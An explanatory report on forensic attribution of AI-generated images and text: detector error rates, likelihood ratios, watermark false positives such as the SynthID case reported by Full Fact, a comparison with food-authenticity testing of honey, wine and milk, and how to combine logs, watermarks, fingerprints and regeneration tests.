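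How often a detector wrongly flags human text also depends on the language. *ByteMark* (2026) tests a watermark that works on bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It runs the detector on human writing from five collections. About 2.28% of unmarked texts should have a z-score above 2, but when the detector counted repeats, 5.1% of Chinese texts and 4.0% of German texts did. A provider that checked its detector only on English could therefore wrongly accuse people writing in Chinese more often than it realised.

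Thresholds based on theory can also meet a loose false positive target but miss a strict one. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on 6,791 human-written answers in which the false positive rate exceeded its supposed upper limit in seven of eight settings. The measured rates met the target when thresholds were meant to keep them below 1%, but three of the four versions missed it when the target was 0.01%. However, one false positive among 6,791 texts is already a rate of 0.015%, so the failures at the stricter setting could come from very few texts.

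### Error rates from reference samples

Learned image detectors and fingerprint tests usually have no such theory behind them, so their developers have to run the tests on outputs whose source they know and count the mistakes. If a test makes no mistakes on *n* independent samples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 samples without a mistake. With 500 texts, the early watermark studies could only have shown that the rate was below about 0.6%.

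More samples don't help if they differ from the disputed item. A false-attribution rate measured on unedited photographs is a poor guide to the rate for photographs that someone has retouched, compressed and posted online. For a watermark detector, the reference photographs must also be free of the mark, which is harder to ensure now that some phones add it to edited pictures.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, describes a failure that may have had this cause. Social media users claimed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that a video of him in a café was fake. They cited a detector made by the company Hive, which rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Somebody had apparently applied a filter or light edit that blurred the background. Other detectors also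 make this mistake. According to IDMO's *Audit*, three of the five detectors in a NewsGuard audit frequently misclassified real images as AI-generated.

A score of 96.9% also isn't a false positive rate. A classifier's scores are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the results it scores at 90% are correct. But calibration holds only for the mix of items the developer checked it on. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a set of videos that is half real and half AI-generated. A score of 96.9% then has a likelihood ratio of about 31, meaning that an AI-generated video is about 31 times as likely as a real one to get that score. If only 1% of the videos on a platform are AI-generated, about three in four videos with that score are real.

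In a closed-set attribution test, the scores for the listed models add up to 100% even if the output came from an unlisted source. A score of 97% for model M means that M fits the output much better than the other listed models do, but M may still fit it badly.

### Full Fact and the politicians' pictures

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported apparent false matches for five images shared by politicians. The detector had flagged the images as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who had posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

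The update suggests that Google found something worth changing, but it doesn't show what went wrong with these five images. Google might have corrected a misreading of unmarked pictures, or changed what the detector reports when it finds a real mark. Each image has at least four possible explanations, and testing them requires different evidence.

The detector may have reported a watermark that wasn't there. In February 2026 the photographer Georg Berg reported to Google that SynthID was flagging authentic photographs as made with Google AI after they were edited in Adobe Lightroom. Berg (2026) blamed professional masking tools, which change selected parts of a picture. This is one person's account, but anyone with the original file could run a similar check by testing it before and after each edit. If the flag first appears after a step that used no AI tool that adds SynthID, the likely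 cause is a detector error.

The error could also occur after the detector has read the image correctly. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot three times about the same picture from the White House. Gemini first answered that Google's AI tools had manipulated the picture, but the third time it answered that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when a user submitted a second file in a chat, Gemini tended to repeat its result for the first. For example, it failed to report the mark in a marked video submitted after an unmarked image. Lead Stories suspected that the cause was how Google had built the detector into the chatbot. The separate SynthID Detector may not share this fault, so these cases don't explain Full Fact's results.

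Another possibility is that the mark was real and came from a small edit, which is how the congressman explained the one on his holiday photograph. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID mark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a picture. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told the charity a mark can't show whether AI made a new image or only modified an existing one. The file's editing history, or whoever prepared the picture, could confirm a small edit.

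The person who posted the image may also have been mistaken about the whole image. Politicians often share images from staff, supporters or agencies, and may not know how they were made. A denial from the photographer, backed by the camera's original file, is much stronger evidence than a denial from whoever posted the image.

Finally, someone may have forged the mark. This seems less likely for pictures that politicians posted themselves, because the forger would have had to alter the file before it went online. Forgery would be more plausible if the flagged file were a copy from another account. Comparing the copy with the politician's own file would help show whether the mark was forged.

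Even if all five flags were detector errors, calculating a false attribution rate would also require the total number of unmarked images the detector checked, including those it correctly left unflagged. A detector that wrongly flags one in a million unmarked images would flag about 100 if people submitted 100 million, and those 100 are the images most likely to attract complaints.

### Reporting a result

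An examiner's report should give enough detail for a reader to see which errors the test could have made. Suppose, with invented figures, that an examiner wants to know whether model A made a disputed image. The examiner runs the test on 10,000 images from A and 10,000 photographs and images from seven other generators. The examiner also tests 2,000 images from two fine-tunes of A, because the test is most likely to confuse A with a close relative.

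The threshold accepts 9,500 of A's images, 12 from other sources and 1,700 from the fine-tunes. The disputed image passes narrowly. Its score falls in a small range that contains 1,200 of A's images, 6 from other sources and 200 from the fine-tunes. The likelihood ratio for A against the other sources is (1,200/10,000)/(6/10,000) = 200. For A against its fine-tunes, it is (1,200/10,000)/(200/2,000) = 1.2, which is almost no evidence either way.

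If we used only the fact that the image passed, the ratio against the other sources would be 0.95/0.0012, or about 790. That would overstate the evidence, because it treats an image that barely passed like one that passed easily. The ratio of 200 depends on only six images, so allowing for chance in that count, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 550.

| Item | Entry in the report |
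|---|---|
| Candidate list | Model A and seven other generators, with photographs and two fine-tunes of A as further alternatives |
| Threshold | Chosen before the examiner saw the disputed image; accepts 95% of A's images |
| Tested error rate | 0.12% for photographs and other generators; 85% for the fine-tunes |
| Tests run | One image, checked once against A |
| Likelihood ratio | About 200 against the other sources (plausible range 90 to 550); 1.2 against the fine-tunes |
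| Conclusion | Strong support for A or one of its fine-tunes over the other sources tested; inconclusive between A and the fine-tunes |

The examiner should convert the likelihood ratio into a probability that A made the image only if the report also states a base rate and explains where it comes from. If the ratio is 200 and A and the other sources are the only possibilities, a base rate of 1% gives a probability of 67%, while a base rate of 50% gives 99.5%. Other evidence, such as who had access to the model, affects which base rate is reasonable, and a court may want to judge that evidence for itself.

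Attribution reports should allow the answer "inconclusive" when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, or when the file is so damaged that the tested error rates no longer apply. This answer differs from "none of the known models", which is a finding that the listed models fit poorly.

Laboratories also need to report how often they call a result inconclusive, because leaving hard cases undecided can make a test seem more reliable. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 images that model A didn't make, wrongly assigns 10 to A and calls 400 inconclusive. Its false attribution rate is 1% across all the images but 1.7% across the 600 it decided. A person whose image received a definite answer needs the second figure.

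## How food testing came to check labels against chemistry

Food inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A jar of honey comes with a label and paperwork, much as an AI image may come with a watermark or a signed record. The honey's chemical make-up depends on the plants, bees and region that produced it, regardless of the label.

An EU regulation of 2002 made traceability compulsory for all food and feed businesses, but the records are only as reliable as the people who fill them in. Varrà, Zanardi and colleagues (2023), in *Isotope Fingerprinting as a Backup for Modern Safety and Traceability Systems*, mention a fraud in which British sellers passed off beef from South America and mainland Europe as "best British beef". They report that false or missing origin labels on animal products have risen sharply in recent years, while adulteration and counterfeiting have declined.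 Relabelling leaves the meat unchanged, so an inspector can check its chemistry against the label. Food control has used isotope measurements for such checks since around the 1990s.

### What makes a food's composition informative

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses. Laboratories compare the ratio of heavy to light atoms in a sample, *R*, with the ratio in an international standard:

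δ = (*R*sample / *R*standard − 1) × 1,000.

The result is in parts per thousand (‰), and a more negative value means fewer heavy atoms. The table lists the main kinds of measurement and draws on two reviews, *Geographical Origin Authentication of Agri-Food Products* (Katerinopoulou, Kontogeorgos and colleagues, 2020) and *An Overview on the Application of Chemometrics Tools in Food Authenticity* (González-Domínguez, Sayago and Fernández-Recamales, 2022).

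| Measurement | Natural process behind it | What it can help check |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon isotopes | Plants take up light carbon more readily than heavy carbon, but cane and maize favour it less than most | Which kind of plant made a sugar |
| Oxygen and hydrogen isotopes | Evaporation and rainfall change the share of heavy water from place to place | Region |
| Nitrogen isotopes | Synthetic fertiliser contains less heavy nitrogen than organic fertiliser | Organic farming |
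| Trace elements | Roots take up metals from the local soil, in amounts that depend on its acidity, moisture and clay | Region |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) profile | Plants, animals and processing each contribute to the mix of compounds | Plant source, region, added ingredients |
| DNA | Each species has its own sequences | Species |

To make an NMR profile, a laboratory puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies at which its atoms, usually hydrogen, respond. The frequency depends on the neighbouring atoms, so a single scan gives a spectrum that reflects many compounds. DNA is more specific but gives little information about where a food comes from, and filtering the pollen out of honey removes most of the plant DNA.

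These measurements can identify a source only when compared with samples known to be genuine. An oxygen value that is normal for a Sicilian wine, for example, may be suspicious in a German one. Katerinopoulou and colleagues say that all these methods need a databank of genuine samples.

Food chemists also choose between closed-set and open-set tests. González-Domínguez and colleagues distinguish discriminant analysis, which divides all possible measurements among the listed classes, from class modelling, which draws a separate boundary around each class, so that a sample can fall inside one, several or none.

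### Comparing honey with its own protein

Most plants that bees visit use C3 photosynthesis, which strongly favours light carbon. Sugar cane and maize use C4 photosynthesis, which favours it less. Pure honey typically has a carbon value between −28‰ and −22.5‰, whereas cane and maize sugar are close to −9.7‰, according to *Determining the Authenticity of Ghanaian Honeys Using Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis (SIRA)*.

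The natural range is wide enough to hide some added cane sugar. Chemists therefore compare each honey with the small amount of protein it contains. In pure honey, the sugars and the protein should have similar carbon values because they come from the same source. Syrup contains almost no protein, so adding it changes the value of the honey but not of the protein, as *Authentication of Indian Honey Based on Carbon Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis* explains. The share of cane or maize sugar is

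C4 sugar (%) = 100 × (δprotein − δhoney) / (δprotein + 9.7).

The table applies this formula to invented jars whose protein has a value of −25‰. It assumes that the original honey had the same value and that rice syrup, from a C3 plant, has −27‰.

| Contents | Honey value | Protein minus honey | Calculated C4 sugar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure honey | −25.0‰ | 0 | 0% | Pass |
| 5% cane syrup | −24.2‰ | −0.8‰ | 5% | Pass |
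| 20% cane syrup | −21.9‰ | −3.1‰ | 20% | Fail |
| 20% rice syrup | −25.4‰ | +0.4‰ | −2.6% | Pass |

A honey fails the official method if the calculated share is above 7%. AOAC International's *C-4 Plant Sugars in Honey* (2023) dates the method to 1998, with a revision in 2013. Laboratories also use a difference of 1‰ between protein and honey as a limit. The two limits agree exactly only when the protein is at about −24‰. At −25‰, a difference of 1‰ corresponds to a share of 6.5%.

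In the 2018 study *Authenticity and geographic origin of global honeys determined using carbon isotope ratios*, 17 of 95 commercial honeys were suspicious because they exceeded the test's 7% limit. But the calculated share of cane sugar isn't always a real quantity. Among 98 Indian honeys, it ranged from −19% to 29%, and honey can't contain a negative amount of sugar. A negative result means only that the honey has less heavy carbon than its protein, which could be due to natural variation or to syrup from a C3 plant.

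### The move to rice and beet syrup

Adulterators responded by changing their ingredients. Between October 2021 and February 2022, authorities in 17 European countries sampled 320 consignments of imported honey and sent the samples to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023) considered 147 of the consignments (46%) suspicious. The established carbon test for cane and maize syrup was not effective at finding them. Ždiniaková and colleagues conclude that adulterators had replaced those syrups with others, mostly from rice, wheat or sugar beet, which are all C3 plants.

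Sellers have an economic incentive to adulterate honey with syrup. Imported honey cost an average of €2.32 per kilogram in 2021, and rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60. Some producers now make syrups that closely imitate the sugar profile of genuine honey.

The JRC needed other methods to find the new syrups. One measures carbon isotopes separately in fructose, glucose, larger sugars and protein, and compares every pair. Others look for substances that syrup production leaves behind, such as long sugar chains from starch that has not fully broken down. The JRC treated a consignment as suspicious if it had even one abnormal result.

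Under this rule, a genuine honey can fail in many ways. The isotope method alone makes ten comparisons, with limits based on 451 authentic honeys and a confidence level of 99.7%. If each comparison wrongly flagged 0.3% of genuine honeys, together they could flag up to 3%. The JRC reduced this risk by widening the limits to allow for measurement error, for example raising the permitted difference between fructose and glucose from 1.0‰ to 1.33‰. False alarms from the isotope comparisons therefore can't explain a suspicion rate of 46%, but the report gives no comparable error rate for the tests that look for substances left by syrup production.

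An earlier European survey, in 2015–17, found that 14% of samples failed. The later survey used more sensitive methods, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that fraud tripled. The JRC also couldn't estimate how much syrup the honey contained, and its laboratory accreditation didn't cover the methods it used. An authority that wanted to prosecute might have to test the honey again.

Paper records remained useful even when the chemistry raised the suspicion, because the laboratory result alone could have misled investigators about where the honey came from. All ten consignments from the United Kingdom were suspicious, but the traceability documents suggested that British firms might have only processed and re-exported honey from other countries.

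### False alarms for manuka honey

The carbon test also wrongly flags some genuine honey. In *Modified sugar adulteration test applied to New Zealand honey*, Frew, McComb and colleagues (2013) tested 64 honeys they knew to be authentic because they came directly from hives. Of the manuka honeys, an expensive New Zealand type, 37% failed the test for cane and maize sugar.

One suspected cause was pollen, which can remain in the extracted protein and change its carbon value. Rogers (2013) reported a trial in which ten laboratories compared results after filtering or spinning out the pollen. Their results agreed to within about 0.2‰ for honey and 0.3‰ for protein, but agreement between laboratories doesn't show that a test is accurate. When Frew and colleagues removed the pollen, 60% of the manuka honeys that had failed still failed. About 22% of all the genuine manuka honeys would therefore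 fail even with the pollen removed.

A chemical reaction in the honey seems to explain much of the remaining problem. Manuka honey contains dihydroxyacetone, which gradually turns into methylglyoxal, the compound buyers value. *The Unique Manuka Effect* (Rogers, Grainger and Manley-Harris, 2014) identified this conversion as the main reason the apparent share of cane or maize sugar grows over time. Heating and storage make it grow faster. *C4 sugar adulteration methodology* (Grainger, 2022) reports that researchers suspect the protein's carbon value becomes more negative, which widens the gap between protein and honey just as added cane sugar would. Honeys with more than 250 milligrams of methylglyoxal per kilogram often fail, so the test is most likely to give false positives for the most sought-after honey.

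New Zealand now uses a separate definition to check whether honey is manuka. *Quality of Commercially Available Manuka Honey Expressed by Pollen Composition, Diastase Activity* describes this definition, which combines four chemical markers with DNA from manuka pollen. A honey could meet it and still fail the carbon test.

### Disputes over NMR databases

An NMR profile can reveal syrup from both C3 and C4 plants, but only when compared with a database of genuine honey. Private companies own the largest databases. *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022) puts commercial databases at more than 20,000 samples, while most published honey studies used far fewer. Outsiders usually can't check which honeys a private database contains.

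Walker and colleagues, who work with the UK's Government Chemist, examined a dispute that began in November 2020, when a newspaper reported that supermarket honey contained cheap syrup, citing tests on 13 own-brand jars. The Government Chemist received three of the laboratory certificates. All three honeys passed the carbon test, but the NMR analysis found "foreign sugars" in all of them. Rice syrup could produce this combination, but the certificates didn't identify the foreign sugars, so nobody could check the claim. The certificates also gave two readings for a compound that forms when honey is heated or stored. In one jar, the NMR reading was above the legal limit and the other reading was below it.

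Even a large database may not suit a particular honey. An Australian government review raised concerns that laboratories had judged Australian honey against ranges established mainly with European and Asian samples. Reports based on NMR results had already cut Australian honey sales by an estimated 15% to 30%, at a cost of more than $10 million. A British seminar in 2019 concluded that NMR was "not yet suitable" for enforcing the rules on added sugars, according to the Government Chemist's *UK Honey Authenticity Seminar Report* (2020).

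Disagreement has continued since then. Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity* (2026) reports that the lack of transparency has led to legal disputes. The British environment department, Defra, co-commissioned the *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025), a set of questions that an independent expert could put to a database's owner. The questions cover why the owner accepted some samples and excluded others, whether each sample's origin is traceable, and whether the database covers the natural variation in honey. Another is whether a laboratory should compare a jar sold as manuka with every honey in the database or only with other manuka honeys. Two database owners had offered to let authorities inspect their data, but only in disputes over formal enforcement.

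*Protocol for the Collection of Honey Reference Samples* recommends that, ideally, people independent of the database's owner collect the samples. Otherwise, a mistake about which honeys are genuine could affect every later result without outsiders noticing.

The framework also recommends likelihood ratios where the examiner can state two competing explanations. In a companion paper, also titled *Honey authenticity*, Walker and colleagues show how much these ratios depend on reference data. Their example is diastase, an enzyme that breaks down with heat and age. EU law requires an activity of at least 8 units, and the three supermarket honeys had between 4.4 and 6. But about 8% of honeys from beekeepers and 12% from shops are also below this limit. If every atypical honey falls below it, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.08 = 12.5 using the beekeeper data or 1/0.12 ≈ 8.3 using the shop data, which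 is fairly weak evidence.

The evidence looks much stronger in their example of a syrup marker, but an examiner could easily overstate it. They suppose that every syrup contains the marker and that a laboratory has found it in none of 1,000 genuine honeys. They put the chance of finding it in genuine honey at 0.0009, which gives a ratio of about 1,100. But finding none in 1,000 samples is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would lower the ratio to about 330. Even that figure assumes that the 1,000 samples include honeys like the disputed one.

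### Wine and its official databank

European authorities took a more open approach to ownership with wine. In 1991 the European Community set up an official databank of isotope measurements, and member states sent samples and analyses to its Joint Research Centre (JRC). One reason, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, was the need for better control of alcoholic strength. Winemakers can raise the strength by adding sugar before fermentation, a practice that EU law restricts.

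An NMR method can detect the added sugar by measuring deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at one position in the alcohol molecule. *NMR in the Service of Wine Differentiation* gives typical values of 92.7 parts per million for alcohol from beet sugar, 101.8 for grape sugar and 112.0 for cane sugar. If a wine has a value of 100.0, the estimated share of alcohol from beet sugar is (100.0 − 101.8)/(92.7 − 101.8), or about 20%.

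That estimate uses a typical value for grapes, but the real value varies by region, so an examiner uses a cutoff for wines from the claimed origin. A cutoff of 100.5 would lower the estimate to about 6%, and with a cutoff of 99.5 the wine would pass. The decision can depend more on the reference samples than on the instrument's precision.

A winemaker could try to defeat the test by mixing beet and cane sugar. If 53% of the alcohol came from beet and 47% from cane, the blend would average about 101.8, the same as grapes. But measuring carbon as well leaves the winemaker fewer sugars to choose from. Cane sugar makes the carbon value less negative, so a laboratory that measures both elements can detect a large enough addition.

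The databank needs constant updating, so researchers across the EU add profiles of about 1,600 authentic samples of their countries' wines every year, as Euronews' *How to avoid putting water in your wine* (2017) reports. Laboratories also need to check that their instruments give the right values. In January 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *Enhancing wine authenticity* (2026) announced a certified reference material for analysing alcohol that they can use for this.

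### Melamine and the forged protein reading

Adulterators can also forge a chemical marker. Standard tests for protein in milk measure nitrogen, which protein contains, and multiply the result by a fixed factor, usually 6.38. They also count nitrogen from other sources. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, according to *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening*. A gram of it therefore registers as more than four grams of protein.

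In China, people at milk-collecting stations added melamine to watered-down raw milk, and the nitrogen test did not reveal the fraud. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 294,000 infants and young children had fallen ill by December 2008 and that six had died. Investigators found contaminated infant formula from 22 manufacturers. Parents had complained to one of them, Sanlu, by December 2007. The company found melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local government until August.

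The nitrogen in milk resembles an intrinsic fingerprint because it occurs naturally and isn't added as evidence. The adulterators raised the nitrogen reading without restoring the missing protein, just as someone can forge an image's fingerprint without changing what the image appears to show.

Laboratories can measure melamine directly, but they still need a threshold because small amounts get into food from packaging, pesticides and fertiliser. Many countries set limits of 1 milligram per kilogram for infant food and 2.5 for other food. Sanlu's products contained up to 2,563 milligrams per kilogram, so this case was easy to decide.

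A direct test for melamine would miss a different nitrogen-rich chemical. *Amino Acid Fingerprinting of Authentic Nonfat Dry Milk and Skim Milk Powder* examines amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and how possible adulterants change their profile. To pass such a test, a forger would have to reproduce the balance of many amino acids rather than just raise the nitrogen content.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

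Chemical testing checks the claims on food labels but has not replaced the labels, and EU law now requires more detail on some of them. Under a 2024 directive, honey blends labelled from 14 June 2026 must list their countries of origin and the percentage from each. Inspectors will need ways to check those percentages. Examiners could similarly use AI fingerprints to check watermarks and signed metadata. If a watermark indicates one provider but a reliable fingerprint test strongly favours another company's model, an examiner has reason to suspect that someone forged the watermark.

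The comparison is weaker for outputs without a mark. Honey on sale must have a label, so a chemist usually starts with a specific claim to test, as in source verification. An examiner with an unmarked image may have no such claim, and must then consider every model that could have made it, including some that nobody has sampled.

Reference samples are often easier to get for AI models than for honey. An examiner with access to a model can generate thousands of outputs whose source is certain, whereas a honey collector has to visit hives and make sure nobody has tampered with the samples. But both kinds of test can fail on sources missing from the reference set. Genuine Australian honey can look abnormal in a database of European and Asian samples, just as Livne and colleagues' classifier often misattributed images from unlisted generators. A company that sells AI attribution without disclosing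 its reference samples could face the same disputes as the owners of NMR databases.

Food testing has also done more than AI fingerprinting to compare results between laboratories. *Results of an Interlaboratory Comparison of a Liquid Chromatography–Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (Aries, De Rudder and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which 14 laboratories tested the same six honeys with the method that measures each sugar separately. AI fingerprint tests need similar trials because retraining the same test can change how well it withstands a simple edit.

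Soil chemistry and plant metabolism change much more slowly than AI models. Varrà and colleagues note that the concentrations of some trace elements in the environment are stable for years. Weather affects wine from one vintage to the next, but annual updates to the reference data can keep up. Companies replace AI models within months, and text tests such as ATLAS become less accurate on the new versions. Old reference samples remain useful for old outputs, just as measurements from a past vintage remain useful for wine of that year. But an examiner must collect a model's samples before the company withdraws it, because nobody can generate more afterwards.

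People adapt to evade tests in both fields, but those attacking AI image tests can adapt much faster. Someone adulterating honey has to buy syrup, mix it and pay for a laboratory analysis to try a new recipe. An attacker with a copy of an image test can calculate which pixels to change and try thousands of versions at almost no cost. Such attacks defeated most of the image tests that Yao and Juarez studied.

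The most important difference is how closely the trace is tied to what people value. Cane sugar's carbon value comes from the cane plant, so an adulterator can't change it by learning how the test works. To pass, they have to use a different sugar or put back more honey, which removes the profit. Protein tests lacked this tie because they measured nitrogen, which many other substances also contain. Image fingerprints have the same weakness, since an attacker can change them without visibly changing the picture. Laboratories can therefore publish the carbon test for honey without making cane sugar easier to hide, whereas publishing a working copy of an AI fingerprint test helps attackers defeat it.

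## Choosing and combining the methods

Most investigations need more than one method, and the order in which they are used matters because some evidence disappears. A screenshot doesn't keep the signed record, and a provider may delete its logs on a fixed schedule.

### A working order

The investigator should first preserve the original file, not a screenshot or a copy from an app that compresses pictures, and record its hash and where it came from. All tests should use copies of that file. If only a repost is available, looking for an earlier version may help more than any test. The investigator should also ask likely providers to keep their logs at this stage. Nobody should upload abuse images, like those in the Tennessee case, to a public detector, so the police or an authorised laboratory would have to run the tests.

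The table lists the next four steps and what each result supports.

| Step | Positive result | Negative result | Conflicting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the signed metadata | The signer vouched for this exact file, and may have named the model | Almost nothing, because the record is so easy to lose | If the hash doesn't match, someone changed the file or took the record from another one |
| Run the available watermark detectors | That provider's tool made or edited at least part of the output, barring forgery or a detector error | Some evidence against providers that mark everything, none against the rest | A signed record from A and a watermark from B would fit an output that A's model made and B's tool edited |
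| Ask the provider to search its logs | The service returned this output, or something very like it, at a recorded time | Evidence against that service if its logs are complete | A watermark with no log entry suggests a missing log, a detector error or forgery |
| Run a fingerprint test | The output resembles that model or its relatives more than the other candidates | Little, because even mild edits can remove a fingerprint | A watermark from A and a fingerprint from B's model suggest forgery or editing |

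A missing watermark is weaker evidence that an image came from another source if somebody may have removed the mark. Suppose provider A's detector finds the mark in 98% of A's images after ordinary edits and in almost no other images. A missing mark is then about 50 times as likely for an image from another source as for one from A. But if people have stripped the mark from half of A's images in similar cases, the detector will miss 51% of A's images, and the ratio falls to about two.

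Some outputs lack a mark because the law doesn't require one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the EU's marking duty does not cover source code, translations, grammar corrections or very short text such as captions. Obscuring a background is also exempt, so the congressman's edit to his holiday photograph probably wouldn't have needed a mark in the EU. Providers can mark such outputs anyway, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

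If a picture carries developer A's watermark but has the fingerprint of developer B's model, checking A's logs may reveal the reason. The logs should contain the picture if someone used A's tool to edit an image made by B's model, but not if someone copied A's watermark onto that image.

### Searching a provider's logs

A provider that stores its outputs can check whether a disputed one is among them. An ordinary hash matches only identical files, so for pictures the provider needs a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone compresses or resizes the image. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary guide to its marking rules, calls this "fingerprinting", although it is unrelated to a model's intrinsic fingerprint.

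A large log can produce accidental matches. Suppose each perceptual hash has 64 bits, and two images match if their hashes differ in at most 6 bits. If unrelated images had random hashes, about 4.5 in every trillion pairs would match. The chance that an image would accidentally match something in the log would be about 1 in 220 for a log of a billion images, but 36% for a log of 100 billion, roughly the number of images and videos that Google had marked by May 2026. Real pictures resemble one another more than random codes do, so a person should compare any matching images.

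A confirmed match can reveal the model version, the time and the account, usually more than any other method can. But a match, like a watermark, can also occur when the service only edited a real photograph. When the provider is a party to the dispute, as xAI and Stability AI are in California, an independent expert should supervise the search.

Logging seriously reduces users' privacy, because a provider has to keep a record of everybody's images to be able to trace one harmful image. Storing only perceptual hashes reveals less, but then nobody can confirm a match by looking at the original image. For text, the provider may have to keep the answers themselves, including answers about people's health or legal problems.

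Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional for providers. Those that choose it may log only outputs, must let users control what is stored and for how long, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Someone planning to misuse a service could presumably turn logging off, so failing to find an output in the logs would be weak evidence in that person's favour.

### Asking the model to regenerate the output

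An investigator can also test a claim about a named model by asking that model to redo the disputed output. Desu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models are Self-Watermarked*, start from the idea that a model changes its own work less than other work, because its own work already fits its habits. Let *x* be the disputed output, *y*₁ the claimed model's new version and *y*₂ a rival model's version. If *D* measures the difference between two outputs, the test calculates

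*r* = *D*(*y*₂, *x*) / *D*(*y*₁, *x*)

and accepts the claim if *r* is above 1 + δ. Desu and colleagues mostly use δ = 0.05. If the claimed model's version differs from the original by 0.20 and the rival's by 0.30, *r* is 1.5 and the test accepts the claim.

The test was tried on English sentences that four models had translated from French. A model regenerated a sentence by translating it into French and back. The test recognised between 89% and 100% of the sentences from three of the models, depending on the rival model, but only 51% to 64% of those from the fourth, made by Cohere.

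A provider can strengthen the trace by regenerating each output several times before releasing it. If each round multiplies the difference between any two outputs by at most *L*, where *L* is below 1, the change after *K* rounds is at most *L*ᴷ times the first change. With *L* = 0.5, five rounds reduce it to 1/32 or less. Real models may not meet this condition exactly, but in the experiments the changes shrank and levelled off after about five to seven rounds. After five rounds, the test recognised 73% to 87% of Cohere's sentences. The trace is then partly deliberate, like a watermark, but it has no key and carries no message.

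For images, the software hides an eighth of the pixels, has the model fill them in from the rest, and repeats this for each of the other seven eighths. Desu and colleagues tested five versions of Stable Diffusion on images that each model had already regenerated five times. In 19 of the 20 pairings, the test recognised between 81.5% and 100% of the claimed model's images. The exception was the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with Stable Diffusion 2 as the rival, where the test recognised only 16.5%. These results are weak evidence of how well the test works on ordinary images, which nobody has regenerated in advance.

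The method needs no secret key or trained classifier, and a judge can compare the two new versions side by side. However, each test covers only two models, so if a third model made the output, the claim still passes whenever the claimed model changes the output sufficiently less than the rival does. The investigator also needs the right version of the claimed model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

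### Three investigations

A provider that wants to know whether its service made an image should start with its logs and its watermark detector. If the logs contain the image but the detector finds no mark, someone has probably removed the mark. If the detector finds a mark but complete logs contain no similar image, the provider has reason to suspect that the mark was forged. A fingerprint test becomes more useful if the model also runs outside the service, for example because the provider has published the weights. The logs would not cover images made outside the service, and those images might have no watermark.

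If a journalist has a picture saved from a messaging app, the file has probably lost any signed record. Fingerprint tests are also a poor choice, because the journalist is unlikely to have reference images from every plausible model with the same compression history. A public watermark detector is the best option, since developers train image watermarks to survive compression. Google's detector covers four companies, and the journalist can also try other providers' detectors.

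Companies that sign the EU code must give media and fact-checkers free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of checks. On request, they must also supply a digitally signed copy of the result, including the file's hash and the time of the check. A newspaper could publish this copy so that others can confirm what the detector found and which file it examined. If no detector finds a mark, the newspaper can report only that it found no watermark from the companies it checked, and should not call the picture authentic on that basis.

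An auditor with 200 anonymous texts and no help from providers has neither logs nor watermark keys. The best option is a fingerprint test that pools the texts and compares them with samples of the same kind of writing from each candidate model. The number of different prompts behind the texts matters. Suppose the test's results have a correlation of 0.1 for texts from the same prompt and none for texts from different prompts. Then 200 texts provide as much information as about 143 independent texts if they come from 40 prompts, but only about 34 if they come from 4.

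If the auditor can also question the suspected service, identity questions and a regeneration test could supplement the classifier. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, identity questions caught nearly all the imitations of unrelated models. The auditor may also be able to check for watermarks, because the EU code lets providers keep text detectors from the general public but requires them to give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators and independent researchers.

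### Combining the results

If two tests fail independently, an investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose each of two fingerprint tests matches 95% of model A's images and 1% of other images, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 95. Two matches then have a combined ratio of 95 × 95 = 9,025. If model A made 1% of the images in the pool, the probability that it made an image that matches on both tests is 98.9%.

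Now suppose that 0.5% of the images A didn't make come from a fine-tune of A, and that both tests always mistake this fine-tune for A. Each test still has a false attribution rate of 1%, because it makes fewer mistakes on the other images. But both tests now wrongly match the same image about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The combined ratio is 0.9025/0.005025, or about 180, and the probability that A made the image falls to 64%. Multiplying the two tests' ratios overstated the evidence by a factor of 50. Adding more tests with the same weakness would not help much, because the fine-tune alone keeps the true ratio below 1/0.005 = 200.

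Negative results from two tests can also share a cause. Suppose a watermark detector and a fingerprint test each miss 10% of A's images and wrongly match 1% of other images. If they fail independently, two negative results favour another source by about 98 to 1. If the same heavy edits cause all the misses in both tests, the ratio is only about 10 to 1.

To check whether the tests fail together, the examiner should run them all on the same reference outputs and count the errors they share. Among 10,000 images that A didn't make, the two fingerprint tests above would both be wrong on about 50, compared with one if their errors were independent. The examiner would notice this overlap only if the reference set included images from the fine-tune.

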